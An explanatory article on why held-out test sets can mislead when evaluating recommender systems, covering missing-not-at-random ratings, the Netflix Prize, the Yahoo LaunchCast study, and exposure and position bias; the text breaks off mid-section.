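# Why Held-Out Test Sets Can Mislead About Recommender Systems: Selective Ratings, Feedback Loops and Evaluation from Logged Data

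## What a held-out test set measures

A recommender system is software that picks items, such as films, songs or products, that a particular person is likely to want from a large catalogue. Most such systems learn from a log of users' interactions with items. Some interactions are explicit feedback, such as star ratings, in which users state an opinion. Others are implicit feedback, such as clicks, plays and purchases, which show only that a user did something with an item. If the log has no entry for a user and an item, the user may dislike the item or may never have come across it.

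Developers can test whether a new recommender beats an old one in three established ways. In an online evaluation, usually an A/B test, the service randomly assigns live users to two versions and compares how they respond. In a user study, recruited participants try the system under controlled conditions. In an offline evaluation, the researcher hides part of a log of past user behavior, trains a model on the rest and scores the model's predictions of the hidden part, which is the held-out test set. Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, cite a finding by Zangerle and Bauer that more than 70% of published studies of recommender systems rely on offline evaluation. Few academics have access to a live service with enough users for an A/B test, whereas anyone can download a public log and repeat an experiment on it. Companies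 also use offline evaluation to screen models before live trials.

Held-out testing assumes that a model which predicts withheld interactions well will also recommend well. Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, distinguish two reasons why this assumption may fail. Even an ideal offline test, on complete data, would miss the effects of the interface and of long-term satisfaction. Real tests also fall short of that ideal because their data are sparse and not randomly selected.

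### Ratings, rankings and their scores

The user-item matrix $Y$ has a row for each of $U$ users and a column for each of $I$ items. The entry $Y_{ui}$ is the rating that user $u$ would give to item $i$, so every cell has a value, even if no one ever learns it. A second matrix of the same shape, the observation indicator $O$, has $O_{ui}=1$ if the rating is in the service's log and $O_{ui}=0$ if it is not. Nearly all entries of $O$ are zero. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, in *Recommender Systems*, put the share of observed ratings in well-known data sets at 1% to 5%.

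In rating prediction, the model fills in a number $\hat{Y}_{ui}$ for each pair. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between predicted and true ratings. The mean squared error (MSE) averages the squares of those distances, so a few large mistakes weigh more heavily. Over a set $S$ of user-item pairs,

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(u,i)\in S}|Y_{ui}-\hat{Y}_{ui}|,\qquad \text{MSE}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(u,i)\in S}(Y_{ui}-\hat{Y}_{ui})^2 .$$

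The square root of the MSE, written RMSE, is back on the scale of the ratings.

In top-k recommendation, the model gives each user $u$ a ranked list $L_k(u)$ of $k$ items, and the score depends on how many of the user's relevant items, $\text{rel}(u)$, appear in it. Precision@k is the share of the list that is relevant. Recall@k is the share of the relevant items that made the list:

$$\text{Precision@}k=\frac{|L_k(u)\cap \text{rel}(u)|}{k},\qquad \text{Recall@}k=\frac{|L_k(u)\cap \text{rel}(u)|}{|\text{rel}(u)|}.$$

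Some researchers compute recall by dividing the number of relevant items in the top $k$ by the smaller of $k$ and the user's total number of relevant items, as in *Disentangled Variational Auto-encoder Enhanced by Counterfactual Data for Debiasing Recommendation* (2023). A perfect list then scores 1 even for a user with more than $k$ relevant items.

Neither measure depends on the order of the list. Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) does: it adds up the relevance of the listed items and discounts each by its position. If $g_n$ is 1 when the item in position $n$ is relevant and 0 otherwise,

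$$\text{DCG@}k=\sum_{n=1}^{k}\frac{g_n}{\log_2(n+1)},\qquad \text{NDCG@}k=\frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{best possible DCG@}k}.$$

A relevant item counts 1 in first place, 0.5 in third and a third in seventh. Dividing the sum of these values by the best possible sum gives the normalised version, NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1. Researchers then average each of these scores over users. Metrics with the same name can be calculated differently. *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems* (2022) compared software libraries and found that they all gave the same precision and recall, but not the same NDCG.

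### The target and the naive estimate

The quantity of interest is an average over a target population. If that population is every user-item pair, and $\delta_{ui}$ stands for the model's error on one pair, the true performance is

$$R=\frac{1}{U\cdot I}\sum_{u}\sum_{i}\delta_{ui}.$$

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Recommendations as Treatments* that ranking scores fit the same form. For precision@k, $\delta_{ui}$ is $I/k$ times the item's relevance if the item is in the user's top $k$, and zero otherwise. Other target populations are possible, such as only the pairs with no rating yet.

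No one can compute $R$, because most of $Y$ is unknown. Standard practice is to average over the recorded entries instead:

$$\hat{R}_{\text{naive}}=\frac{1}{\#\{(u,i):O_{ui}=1\}}\sum_{(u,i):O_{ui}=1}\delta_{ui}.$$

Schnabel and colleagues call this the naive estimator. In a held-out test, the sum covers only the hidden part of the log, which the researcher commonly selects at random, for instance by using 80% of interactions for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for the test.

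A random split guarantees that the test set is a fair sample of the same distribution of logged interactions that produced the training data. Let $p_{ui}$ be the observation probability, the chance that the pair $(u,i)$ enters the log. The pair then lands in the training set with probability $0.8\,p_{ui}$ and in the test set with probability $0.1\,p_{ui}$, and the ratio of the two is the same for every pair. A model that has only memorised its training data will do badly on the test set, and a good score should carry over to other interactions recorded in the same way.

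The split has no effect on $p_{ui}$ itself. As the log grows, the naive estimate settles at

$$\frac{\sum_{u,i} p_{ui}\,\delta_{ui}}{\sum_{u,i} p_{ui}},$$

an average of the errors in which each pair counts in proportion to its chance of being recorded. The factor 0.1 cancels. This average differs from $R$ by exactly $\text{Cov}(p,\delta)/\bar p$: the covariance, over all pairs, between observation probability and error, divided by the mean observation probability. The difference vanishes if every pair has the same chance of entering the log, or if that chance happens to be unrelated to the model's errors. The size of the log does not appear in the expression. A hundred times more data would reduce the random scatter and leave the difference as it was.

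The Netflix Prize made scoring on held-out ratings famous. In October 2006 Netflix released about 100 million ratings that 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 films, and offered a million dollars to the first team to lower the RMSE of its own system, Cinematch, by 10%. *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009), a report by a member of the winning team, describes how Netflix held out each customer's last nine ratings (fewer for customers with short histories), about 4.2 million in all, and divided them at random into three sets. Contestants received the Probe set with its ratings, for practice. Scores on the Quiz set appeared on a public leaderboard. Scores on the Test set stayed secret and decided the winner, which reached an RMSE of 0.8567 in 2009, compared with Cinematch's 0.9525.

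A predictor should score about the same on two random parts of one pool of ratings. In *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012), a crude predictor that gives every film its average rating has an RMSE of 1.0528 on the Probe set and 1.0540 on the Quiz set, which were split at random from one held-out pool. Its RMSE is 1.0104 on the training data, which Netflix separated from that pool by date rather than at random. The held-out pool contained many more ratings from people who rate few films, and Koren notes that these are harder to predict.

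All three held-out sets, however, contained only films that customers had rated, while about 99% of the possible ratings were missing. The contest therefore measured how well a model could predict customers' ratings of films they had rated. Someone choosing what to recommend needs to know which unrated films a customer would like.

One of Koren's intermediate results suggests that a predictor can score well on a held-out set without being able to make personalised recommendations. A simple predictor that used only the general tendencies of each user and film, and how these drift over time, had an RMSE of 0.9555. Koren then let each film's average shift with the number of ratings the user had entered that day, and the RMSE fell to 0.9278, well below Cinematch's 0.9514 on the same Quiz set. The improved predictor still did not model how well a film matched a person's tastes, and Koren warned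 that it could not produce personalised recommendations on its own. He hypothesised that people who rate many films in one sitting pick those they remember as especially good or especially bad. If he was right, the predictor scored better partly because it captured how users chose which films to rate. Most of the gain disappeared when he added the same adjustment to a full model of users' tastes.

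### Three ways for ratings to be missing

Statisticians have a vocabulary for this problem, which goes back to Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*. Rubin asked when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to be missing. Write $Y^{\text{obs}}$ for the ratings in the log and $Y^{\text{mis}}$ for all the others. In the notation that Little and Rubin later made standard, there are three cases:

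- Missing completely at random (MCAR): $P(O\mid Y)=P(O)$. Whether a rating is recorded has nothing to do with any rating value.
- Missing at random (MAR): $P(O\mid Y)=P(O\mid Y^{\text{obs}})$. Whether a rating is recorded depends only on values that are themselves in the log.
- Missing not at random (MNAR): $P(O\mid Y)$ still depends on $Y^{\text{mis}}$ after one takes $Y^{\text{obs}}$ into account. The missing rating itself may affect whether it is missing.

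The textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates all three with a weighing scale. If the batteries run out, the missing weights are MCAR. If the scale fails more often on soft surfaces and someone has recorded the surface, the missing weights are MAR. If the scale fails more often under heavy objects, the missing weights are MNAR, and the average of the recorded weights is too low.

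The name "missing at random" is misleading, because the gaps in the data can be quite systematic and still meet the definition. In *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) show that Rubin's definition applies only to the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, whereas most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. Anyone asking whether an estimate is right on average over many possible logs needs the second definition.

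MAR does not make the naive estimate correct. Rubin's result applies to fitting a model by maximizing the probability of the recorded data. Under MAR, that probability splits into one factor for the recording process and another for the ratings, so an analyst can ignore the recording factor when fitting a model of the ratings, provided that the two share no parameters. The result does not cover a plain average over recorded entries. Suppose that a service asks everyone to rate a famous film, and asks only those who gave it five stars to rate the sequel. The missing ratings of the sequel are MAR, because the decision to ask depended only on a recorded rating. But the recorded ratings of the sequel all come from fans of the first film, and so does any test set drawn from them. An analyst could correct for this using the ratings of the first film, but a random split does not.

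Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2007) write in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* that if the observed data have a different distribution from the complete data "for any reason", the test error can be "an arbitrarily poor estimate" of the error on the complete data. They also had reason to think that ratings in real logs are missing not at random (MNAR), because people tend to watch films they expect to like and to rate what they watch, and most users of Yahoo's LaunchCast radio service told them that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

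Marlin and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which a service records only five-star ratings. A model trained on that log will predict five stars for everything, and its held-out error will be zero because the test set also contains only fives. If the true rating of every unrated item is one star, the same model has the worst possible error on the items it was built to judge.

### Two models and one log

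A less extreme case can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose that, of 1,000 user-item pairs, users would rate 800 a 2 and the other 200 a 5. A rating of 2 enters the log with probability 0.02 and a rating of 5 with probability 0.20, so the data are missing not at random (MNAR). Model A predicts 5 for every pair and model B predicts 2.

| | Pairs with true rating 2 | Pairs with true rating 5 | MAE of model A | MAE of model B |
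|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 800 | 200 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Expected log | 16 | 40 | 0.86 | 2.14 |

Model A is wrong by 3 on each of the 800 low pairs, so its true MAE is $800\times 3/1000=2.4$. Model B is wrong by 3 on each of the 200 high pairs, so its true MAE is 0.6. The expected log contains 16 twos and 40 fives. On those 56 entries, model A's MAE is $16\times 3/56\approx 0.86$ and model B's is $40\times 3/56\approx 2.14$. A random split of the log keeps the proportions of twos and fives the same on average, so a held-out test should give about the same two errors and make model A look better, although its true MAE is four times model B's.

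Training on the log adds to the problem because the training data and the test set have the same distortion, so the test does not expose the model's error. Suppose a researcher fits the single constant that minimises squared error. On the log this constant is 4.14, the mean of the recorded ratings, while the best constant for the whole population is 2.6. The held-out MSE is about 1.84 for 4.14 and 4.22 for 2.6, but over all 1,000 pairs the MSE is 3.82 for 4.14 and 1.44 for 2.6.

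Looking more closely at the log would not help either. A population with 714 fives and 286 twos, in which every rating had the same 0.056 chance of being recorded, would also produce an expected log of 40 fives and 16 twos. In that population, model A really would be better. Choosing between the two accounts requires some knowledge of how ratings come to be recorded, which can't be learned from the rating values in the log.

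Schnabel and colleagues adapted the literature's usual version of this example from Steck's *Training and Testing of Recommender Systems on Data Missing not at Random* (2010). One group of users rates all horror films 5 and all romances 1, another group does the reverse, and both rate dramas 3. Because people mostly rate what they like, ratings of 1 are scarce in the log, and the naive MAE is lower for the clearly worse of two prediction matrices.

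Schnabel and colleagues then checked the effect on a film-rating data set that they had completed artificially, so that they knew the true rating for every pair. They revealed about 5% of the ratings, with probabilities chosen to mimic the surplus of high ratings in the original log. They compared two sets of predictions that were perfect except for the same number of errors. The first predicted five for some pairs whose true rating was one, and the second predicted five for some pairs whose true rating was four. The true MAE was 0.102 for the first set and 0.026 for the second, but the naive estimates were 0.011 and 0.173, which reversed the ranking. These estimates varied by only about 0.001 over 50 random draws of the log, so repeating the experiment would have increased confidence in the wrong ranking.

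Top-k scores have a related weakness. By convention, as *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) describes, an item with no recorded feedback in the test data counts as irrelevant, so a recommender gets no credit for suggesting it. Suppose a user would enjoy ten films outside the training data, five well known and five obscure, and the test set contains four of the well-known ones and one of the obscure ones. A recommender that lists the five well-known films has a held-out recall@5 of 0.8, while one that lists the five obscure films has 0.2. Yet both lists contain only films the user would enjoy, and both have a recall of 0.5 against all ten.

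## How users' choices about what to rate distort the test set

Public sets of ratings are full of high values. Marlin and colleagues show this for the film data sets EachMovie, MovieLens and Netflix, and on YouTube about 90% of ratings took the highest value. They suggest that people may like most items, with every rating equally likely to enter the log, or may like few items and mostly rate the ones they like. As the example with twos and fives showed, the logged ratings can fit either explanation.

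To choose between them, a researcher needs to know what the same people think of items they did not pick. Yahoo's LaunchCast radio service offered a way to find out. Listeners could rate the current song from one to five stars, and their ratings influenced what the service played for them.

### The LaunchCast study

Between 22 August and 12 September 2006, 35,786 listeners in the United States joined a study by Marlin and colleagues through a link in the LaunchCast player. Each participant answered 16 multiple-choice questions and then rated ten songs, which the researchers drew at random from a fixed set of 1,000. They had drawn that set from all LaunchCast songs with at least 500 existing ratings. Participants saw the artist and title and could play a 30-second clip before rating.

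Most of the analysis covers 5,400 participants who had already rated at least ten songs in normal use. Their ratings in the LaunchCast log were of songs they chose to rate, while their ratings in the study were of songs picked at random, and both sets covered the same 1,000 songs. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the ratings of randomly picked songs.

The researchers also compared the two sets song by song. Let $P_R(v)$ and $P_S(v)$ be the shares of rating $v$ among a song's random and self-chosen ratings. The symmetrised Kullback-Leibler divergence between them is

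$$\sum_{v=1}^{5}\big(P_R(v)-P_S(v)\big)\log_2\frac{P_R(v)}{P_S(v)},$$

which is zero when the two distributions are the same. The median over the songs was 0.875 bits. For a sense of scale, a song that 20% of people liked in one sample and 57% liked in the other would have a divergence of 0.89 bits. Each song had only about 54 random ratings, so chance alone would produce some divergence, but a rough calculation puts that at about 0.2 bits.

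The gap seems to come from which songs people rated, rather than from people answering differently in a study than they do while listening to the radio. In about 1,700 cases, the same person had rated the same song in both settings, and the two ratings agreed well. These cases include only songs that the listener had heard and chosen to rate, so they can't show how well a 30-second clip stands in for hearing an unfamiliar song on the radio.

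One survey question asked how often participants rate a song they hear, given how they feel about it.

| How often they rate it | Hate it | Don't like it | Neutral | Like it | Love it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.8% | 4.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Very infrequently | 1.6% | 4.2% | 9.5% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Infrequently | 1.6% | 4.4% | 24.9% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Often | 12.5% | 22.5% | 26.8% | 25.3% | 5.5% |
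| Very often | 77.6% | 64.2% | 36.5% | 72.6% | 93.9% |

When asked directly, 64.85% of participants said their preferences affect whether they rate a song. In a later review, Marlin and colleagues call the dip in the middle of the table an apathy effect. Rating was a listener's only control over what LaunchCast played, so people had no reason to rate a song unless they wanted to hear it more or less often.

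Yahoo! later released a version of the data, known as Yahoo! R3. It contains 311,704 self-chosen ratings by 15,400 users, and ten ratings of randomly chosen items from each of 5,400 of those users. Researchers now often use it to test methods that reweight logged ratings.

### Estimating the chance that a rating enters the log

With both kinds of rating, one can estimate how the chance of recording a rating depends on its value. The model that Marlin and colleagues used for this, CPT-v, comes from earlier work by Marlin, Roweis and Zemel, in *Unsupervised Learning with Non-Ignorable Missing Data*. The name refers to a conditional probability table with one entry for each rating value $v$:

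$$\mu_v=P(O_{ui}=1\mid Y_{ui}=v).$$

The estimate of $\mu_v$ is a ratio. Its numerator is the share of all user-song pairs for which the log contains a rating of $v$, and its denominator is the share of random ratings equal to $v$. If, say, 4% of random ratings were fives and the log held a five for 0.9% of all pairs, $\mu_5$ would be 0.225. Using 400 participants whom they kept out of the later experiments, the researchers obtained these values:

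| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of entering the log | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.027 | 0.063 | 0.225 |

A five-star opinion was thus about 16 times as likely to reach the log as a one-star opinion.

They then tested whether this knowledge improves predictions. Their baseline was a mixture model, which sorts listeners into groups and gives each group its own probabilities of one to five stars for every song. The plain version ignores missing ratings, as MAR would allow, while the CPT-v version takes them into account. If a group would give a song rating $v$ with probability $\beta_v$, and such a rating is recorded with probability $\mu_v$, then a recorded rating of $v$ contributes $\mu_v\beta_v$ to the likelihood and a missing rating contributes $\sum_v(1-\mu_v)\beta_v$. A missing rating is then weak evidence that the listener would not have given the song five stars.

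Both versions trained on about 218,000 self-chosen ratings from 10,000 users and predicted 50,000 random ratings. The best mean absolute error was 1.2126 for the plain mixture and 0.7148 for the version with CPT-v, over 40% lower. However, the researchers gave the CPT-v version an advantage by fixing $\mu$ at the values above, which came from random ratings.

Could one estimate $\mu$ from an ordinary log, with no random ratings at all? Marlin (2008), in *Missing Data Problems in Machine Learning*, proves that it is possible in principle if CPT-v is true. Take the earlier example, in which 80% of true ratings are twos, 20% are fives, and the two values enter the log with probabilities 0.02 and 0.20. Suppose that these are the ratings of one song. The log has a two from 1.6% of users and a five from 4%. Now add a second song on which users split evenly, so that the log has a two from 1% of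 users and a five from 10%. Dividing each recorded share by the matching $\mu$ gives the true shares, which must add up to 1 for each song:

$$\frac{0.016}{\mu_2}+\frac{0.04}{\mu_5}=1,\qquad \frac{0.01}{\mu_2}+\frac{0.10}{\mu_5}=1.$$

The only solution is $\mu_2=0.02$ and $\mu_5=0.20$. If every rating had the same 0.056 chance of entering the log, 5.6% of users would have rated each song. That matches the first song but not the second, which 11% of users have rated.

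This argument fails if songs differ in their chance of being rated for reasons other than taste, for example if the station plays the second song twice as often. They almost certainly do. *Candidate Set Sampling for Evaluating Top-N Recommendation* (2023) uses the Gini index, which is 0 when every song has the same number of ratings, to measure how unevenly the ratings in Yahoo! R3 are spread across songs. The index is 0.56 for ratings of songs that users chose and 0.08 for ratings of songs picked at random.

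Marlin and Zemel (2009), in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, therefore extended CPT-v to a model that they call Logit-vd:

$$P(O_{ui}=1\mid Y_{ui}=v)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-(\sigma_v+\omega_i)\big)}.$$

Here $\sigma_v$ is the rating value's effect, which is the same for all items, and $\omega_i$ is an effect of the item, which could reflect heavy promotion. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) uses the term multifactorial bias for selection that depends on both the item and the rating value.

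Estimating the recording process from a log alone also proved difficult in practice. When Marlin and colleagues fitted $\mu$ together with the listener groups, the fit converged to a solution in which almost every missing rating was a two. Its predictions still beat the plain mixture's but fell far short of the 0.7148 achieved with $\mu$ fixed.

### Did listeners skip the songs they hated, or never hear them?

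The survey and the estimates seem to disagree. About 90% of participants said they often or very often rate a song they hate, yet a one-star opinion had only a 1.4% chance of reaching the log. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) reports that one star is still the most frequent self-chosen rating in the public data, followed by five stars. A listener who hated 16 songs for every song they loved would leave about as many one-star ratings as five-star ratings.

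The survey question was about songs that people hear, whereas $\mu_v$ covers all songs, heard or not. A listener rates the song that is playing, so

$$\mu_v=P(\text{heard}\mid v)\times P(\text{rated}\mid\text{heard},v).$$

Suppose that LaunchCast had played every song with the same probability. That probability would have to be at least 0.225, because listeners rated 22.5% of the songs they loved and could rate only songs they heard. They rated 1.4% of the songs they hated, so they would have rated at most $0.014/0.225$, or about 6%, of the hated songs they heard. The survey answers would fit that figure only if participants were wildly wrong about their own habits. If listeners instead rated 80% of the hated songs they heard and all of the loved ones, they had heard 1.75% of the songs they hated and 22.5% of those they loved. Exposure that unequal would reconcile the survey answers with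 the rating rates, and it is plausible on a service that chose songs using the listener's own ratings.

*Response Aware Model-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2012) generated artificial ratings to resemble the LaunchCast data. It gave every user the same 20% chance of coming across any item, and a 7.3% chance of rating a one-star item once they had come across it. Together, these give a 1.46% chance of rating a one-star item, close to the 1.4% above, but it is hard to reconcile the survey with listeners rating 7% of the hated songs they hear.

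Yahoo! R3 does not record which songs a listener heard and left unrated, so no one can settle the matter with it, and Ling and colleagues could test their models on such items only in the simulation. A simulation that covers only what people do with songs they have heard may also misrepresent a log. *Synthetic Nearest Neighbors* (2026), for example, makes ratings more likely to appear the further they are from three stars, in either direction. This resembles the habits LaunchCast listeners reported, but the estimated chance of a rating reaching the log is high only at the top of the scale.

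Exposure also affects whether the missing ratings are missing not at random (MNAR). If LaunchCast chose songs using only the ratings a listener had already entered, and listeners rated everything they heard, whether a rating was missing would depend only on recorded values. The data would then be missing at random (MAR), yet self-chosen ratings would still be higher than random ones. Marlin and colleagues acknowledge that a difference between the two distributions is not conclusive evidence of MNAR, because MAR can hold for the full process while a comparison of simple rating counts still shows a gap. They consider the case against MAR compelling once the survey is added, and the neutral column supports them, since people who have heard a song and feel indifferent to it say that they often don't bother to rate it. The distinction matters less for a held-out test, because a plain average over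 recorded ratings can be wrong under MAR too.

### Two test sets with opposite winners

The standard test on held-out self-chosen ratings would not have revealed the weakness of the plain mixture model. Marlin and Zemel trained models on self-chosen ratings and scored each twice, on ten held-out self-chosen ratings per user and on the ten random ratings from the study. On the self-chosen ratings, the plain mixture beat both CPT-v and Logit-vd by a significant margin. On the random ratings, both of those models beat the plain mixture, matrix factorisation and a nearest-neighbour method, with Logit-vd slightly ahead of CPT-v.

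Marlin ran a similar comparison in 2008, holding out one self-chosen rating per user, and reports the exact errors. These are mean absolute errors divided by 1.6, the expected error if predictions and ratings were both uniformly random. The test users were not in the training set.

| Model | Error on self-chosen ratings | Error on random ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mixture | 0.578 | 0.773 |
| Mixture with CPT-v | 0.666 | 0.543 |
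| Mixture with Logit-vd | 0.703 | 0.504 |
| Mixture with CPT-v, $\mu$ from 400 extra users | 0.709 | 0.446 |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine | 0.551 | 0.718 |
| The same, with a term for items the user did not choose | 0.551 | 0.455 |

The ranking of the four mixture models on one test is the reverse of their ranking on the other. A researcher with only an ordinary held-out set would have picked the model that did worst on songs in general.

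The last two rows show a different failure. They compare two versions of a restricted Boltzmann machine, a neural network with one layer of hidden units. Marlin's modified version predicts differently for items that a user chose to rate and items that the user did not, and it also trained on random ratings from the 400 extra users. Its error on random ratings was 37% lower than the standard version's, but their errors on held-out self-chosen ratings were indistinguishable. A model can therefore be more accurate on random ratings without being less accurate on self-chosen ones.

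As in the example with twos and fives, users' choices about what to rate shape both the training data and the test data. A model that corrects for this selection loses some accuracy on the test ratings and so looks worse.

Users' choices about what to rate also affect tuning. Marlin used each test set to select the number of listener groups in the plain mixture model. The model did best with five groups when tested on ratings of songs that listeners had chosen themselves, but with one group when tested on ratings of randomly selected songs. The extra groups helped the model fit the self-chosen ratings but made its predictions for songs in general somewhat worse.

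Marlin also repeated the experiment in a setting where he controlled which ratings were hidden. Jester, a joke recommender, required every new user to rate the same ten jokes, so he could take 15,000 complete sets of ten ratings, convert them to a five-point scale and hide some of them. A rating of $v$ stayed visible with probability $s(v-3)+0.5$. At $s=0$ every rating had an even chance of staying visible, and at $s=0.25$ every 5 stayed and every 1 was hidden. As $s$ grew, the plain mixture's error on randomly chosen jokes went up. Its error on the visible ratings, which is the usual held-out score, went down because those ratings bunched together at the top of the scale and became easier to predict.

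Other researchers have found the same reversal with other models. Ling and colleagues used matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from the two lists. On Yahoo! R3, the ordinary version had the lowest error on held-out self-chosen ratings. On the random ratings, two versions that also modelled which ratings get recorded had 4.1% and 4.9% lower error than the ordinary one. These gains are much smaller than the 25% to 40% that Marlin reports for his models, though Ling and colleagues measured root mean squared error and Marlin measured mean absolute error. *Probabilistic Matrix Factorization with Non-random Missing Data* (2014) describes a factorisation model that treats the recording process more flexibly. It outperformed both a version of itself that assumed ratings were missing at random (MAR) and the earlier mixture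 approach.

The improvement in rankings was also modest. When Marlin ordered each user's ten random songs by predicted rating, the plain mixture had an NDCG of 0.816 and the Logit-vd version 0.840. Much of the reduction in rating error probably came from lowering predictions uniformly, which doesn't change the order of a list. Marlin and colleagues also point out that most of the random songs got low ratings, so the ranking score may mainly reflect how well a model orders songs the user dislikes.

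### How far the LaunchCast results carry

The participants in the LaunchCast study were volunteers, who can be unusual users. *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives* (2025) recruited users of the film site MovieLens for a task of about two hours. The median recruit had rated 849 films, compared with 102 in a sample of other users, and the recruits' average rating was 3.2 instead of 3.7. Such differences can't by themselves explain the gap between self-chosen and random ratings in the LaunchCast study, since both sets came from the same people. They do make the size of the gap uncertain for everyone else, especially for people with fewer than ten ratings, whom the main analysis left out. The results also exclude songs with fewer than 500 ratings, so they don't cover the obscure part of the catalogue, where a recommender has the least data.

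Marlin and colleagues expect that wherever users choose what to rate, their chance of rating an item will depend somewhat on the rating they would give it, but they think the form of this dependence will vary with each service's incentives. Restaurant reviews on Yelp give some support to this. In *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024), people with very few ratings gave mostly five stars, with a second peak at one star, but after about five ratings the peak moved to four. The paper attributes the early pattern to under-reporting, in which people with middling opinions stay silent, and suggests that the later peak may persist because diners go to restaurants they expect to like. *Less Can Be More* (2023) cites work suggesting that Airbnb guests are more likely to leave a review after a good stay.

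*Learning From Missing Data Using Selection Bias in Movie Recommendation* (2015) reports that films with more ratings also have higher ratings in several well-known data sets, and *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* (2026) finds high ratings concentrated on popular items in four public data sets. This pattern would arise if people seek out films they are likely to enjoy, but also if good films become popular. A log without random ratings can't separate the two explanations.

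Data that could separate them are scarce. The Coat data set, which Schnabel and colleagues collected, follows the LaunchCast design on a small scale. *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction* (2026) reports that each of 290 people rated 24 items they chose themselves and 16 random ones, from a range of 300. On a live service, people may not answer at all. For *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024), researchers asked MovieLens users what they expected to think of films before they chose them. They received 28,457 answers to 3,004,020 requests, just under 1%. Users were no more likely to answer for popular films than for obscure ones, but all of the answers came from the 3,199 people who were willing to give any.

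## How the deployed recommender decides what can be observed

LaunchCast listeners could rate only the songs that the station played for them, and the station chose songs partly based on their earlier ratings. Any service that recommends items shapes its own log in a similar way, because it selects the few items, out of thousands or millions, that a user has the chance to click on.

### From the catalogue to the click

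Large recommenders usually work in stages. A fast, rough method retrieves perhaps a few hundred candidates from the catalogue. A slower and more accurate model scores and ranks these candidates, and the interface places the top few on the screen. The user looks at some of those places and clicks on some of the items there. The chance of a click is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{click})=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{shown}\mid\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{seen}\mid\text{shown})\times P(\text{click}\mid\text{seen}).$$

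Suppose that 20% of users would click on a certain film if they saw it. The system shows it to 200 of 1,000 users, 100 of them notice it, and 20 click. Of the 980 users who did not click, 800 were never shown the film, 100 were shown it but overlooked it, and 80 saw it and did not want it. A log that records only clicks does not distinguish these three groups. If the log also records impressions, a researcher can identify the 800, but still cannot tell who overlooked the film from who rejected it. Top-k scores usually count the film as irrelevant to all 980, although 180 of the 900 people who never saw it would have clicked.

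The rules that decide which items users see may have little to do with taste. *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation* (Khatami, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a company's notification system that limits each user's daily messages and resets the count every morning. Events soon after the reset were more likely to trigger a message, so they collected more clicks, and the system began giving them higher relevance scores. The researchers treated saves as a more reliable sign of interest because users could save an item in several ways, not only from a notification, but saves were too rare to replace clicks as training or test data.

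### Exposure times relevance

Liang, McInerney and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation*, turned this distinction into a statistical model. Let $e_{ui}$ be the probability of user $u$'s exposure to item $i$, and let $r_{ui}$, the item's relevance, be the probability that the user clicks on it once exposed. Without exposure there can be no click. For yes/no clicks, the form that *SamWalker++* (2020) uses, the observation probability is then

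$$p_{ui}=e_{ui}\,r_{ui}.$$

In the broad sense of exposure used here, the unexposed include a user whose screen never showed the item, a listener who has never heard of a song, and a New Yorker who lives too far from a Las Vegas restaurant to try it.

A log of clicks gives information about the product of exposure and relevance, but not about each factor separately. An exposure of 0.8 with a relevance of 0.1 gives the same 8% chance of a click as an exposure of 0.1 with a relevance of 0.8. Liang and colleagues separate the factors by assuming that relevance follows a matrix factorisation, so that people with similar histories have similar tastes. In the basic version, they also give every item its own typical level of exposure, because people are more likely to have come across a popular song.

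The model can then estimate why a click is missing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the user had been exposed to an item that they did not click is

$$P(\text{exposed}\mid\text{no click})=\frac{e_{ui}(1-r_{ui})}{1-e_{ui}r_{ui}}.$$

If a user had a 0.5 probability of being exposed to an item and did not click it, the probability that they were exposed is 0.47 for an item of relevance 0.1, but only 0.17 for an item of relevance 0.8. When the model predicts that the user would like an item, it attributes the missing click to a lack of exposure and treats it as only weak evidence of dislike. One listener in the study's data had played only songs by the rock bands Radiohead and Interpol. The model assigned unusually low exposure to the songs by those two bands that the listener had not played, and some of those songs were in the listener's held-out data.

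This reasoning is partly circular, because the model infers exposure from its own estimate of taste. The benefit on held-out data was small. Compared with a standard method that gives all unclicked items the same low weight, recall@20 rose from 0.195 to 0.201 for songs and from 0.128 to 0.139 for bookmarked papers, but fell from 0.122 to 0.118 for venue visits. These tests used a random 20% of the logged interactions, so they could not test whether the exposure estimates were right.

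Liang and colleagues also tried versions that predict exposure from a paper's topics or a venue's location. These versions scored better when they ranked items by exposure times relevance than by relevance alone, as expected, since the held-out clicks are the product of both. For restaurants the higher score may be deserved, because a nearby restaurant is a more useful suggestion. On a service where exposure reflects the old recommender's choices, a model gets the higher score for guessing what the old recommender showed.

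### Position on the screen

Even among the items on the screen, the chance of a look varies. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, describe this with a position-based click model, which they apply to search results but which also suits a ranked list of recommendations. Let $q_k$ be the probability that the user examines position $k$. In the simplest version, the user clicks on a result if and only if they examine it and find it relevant, so

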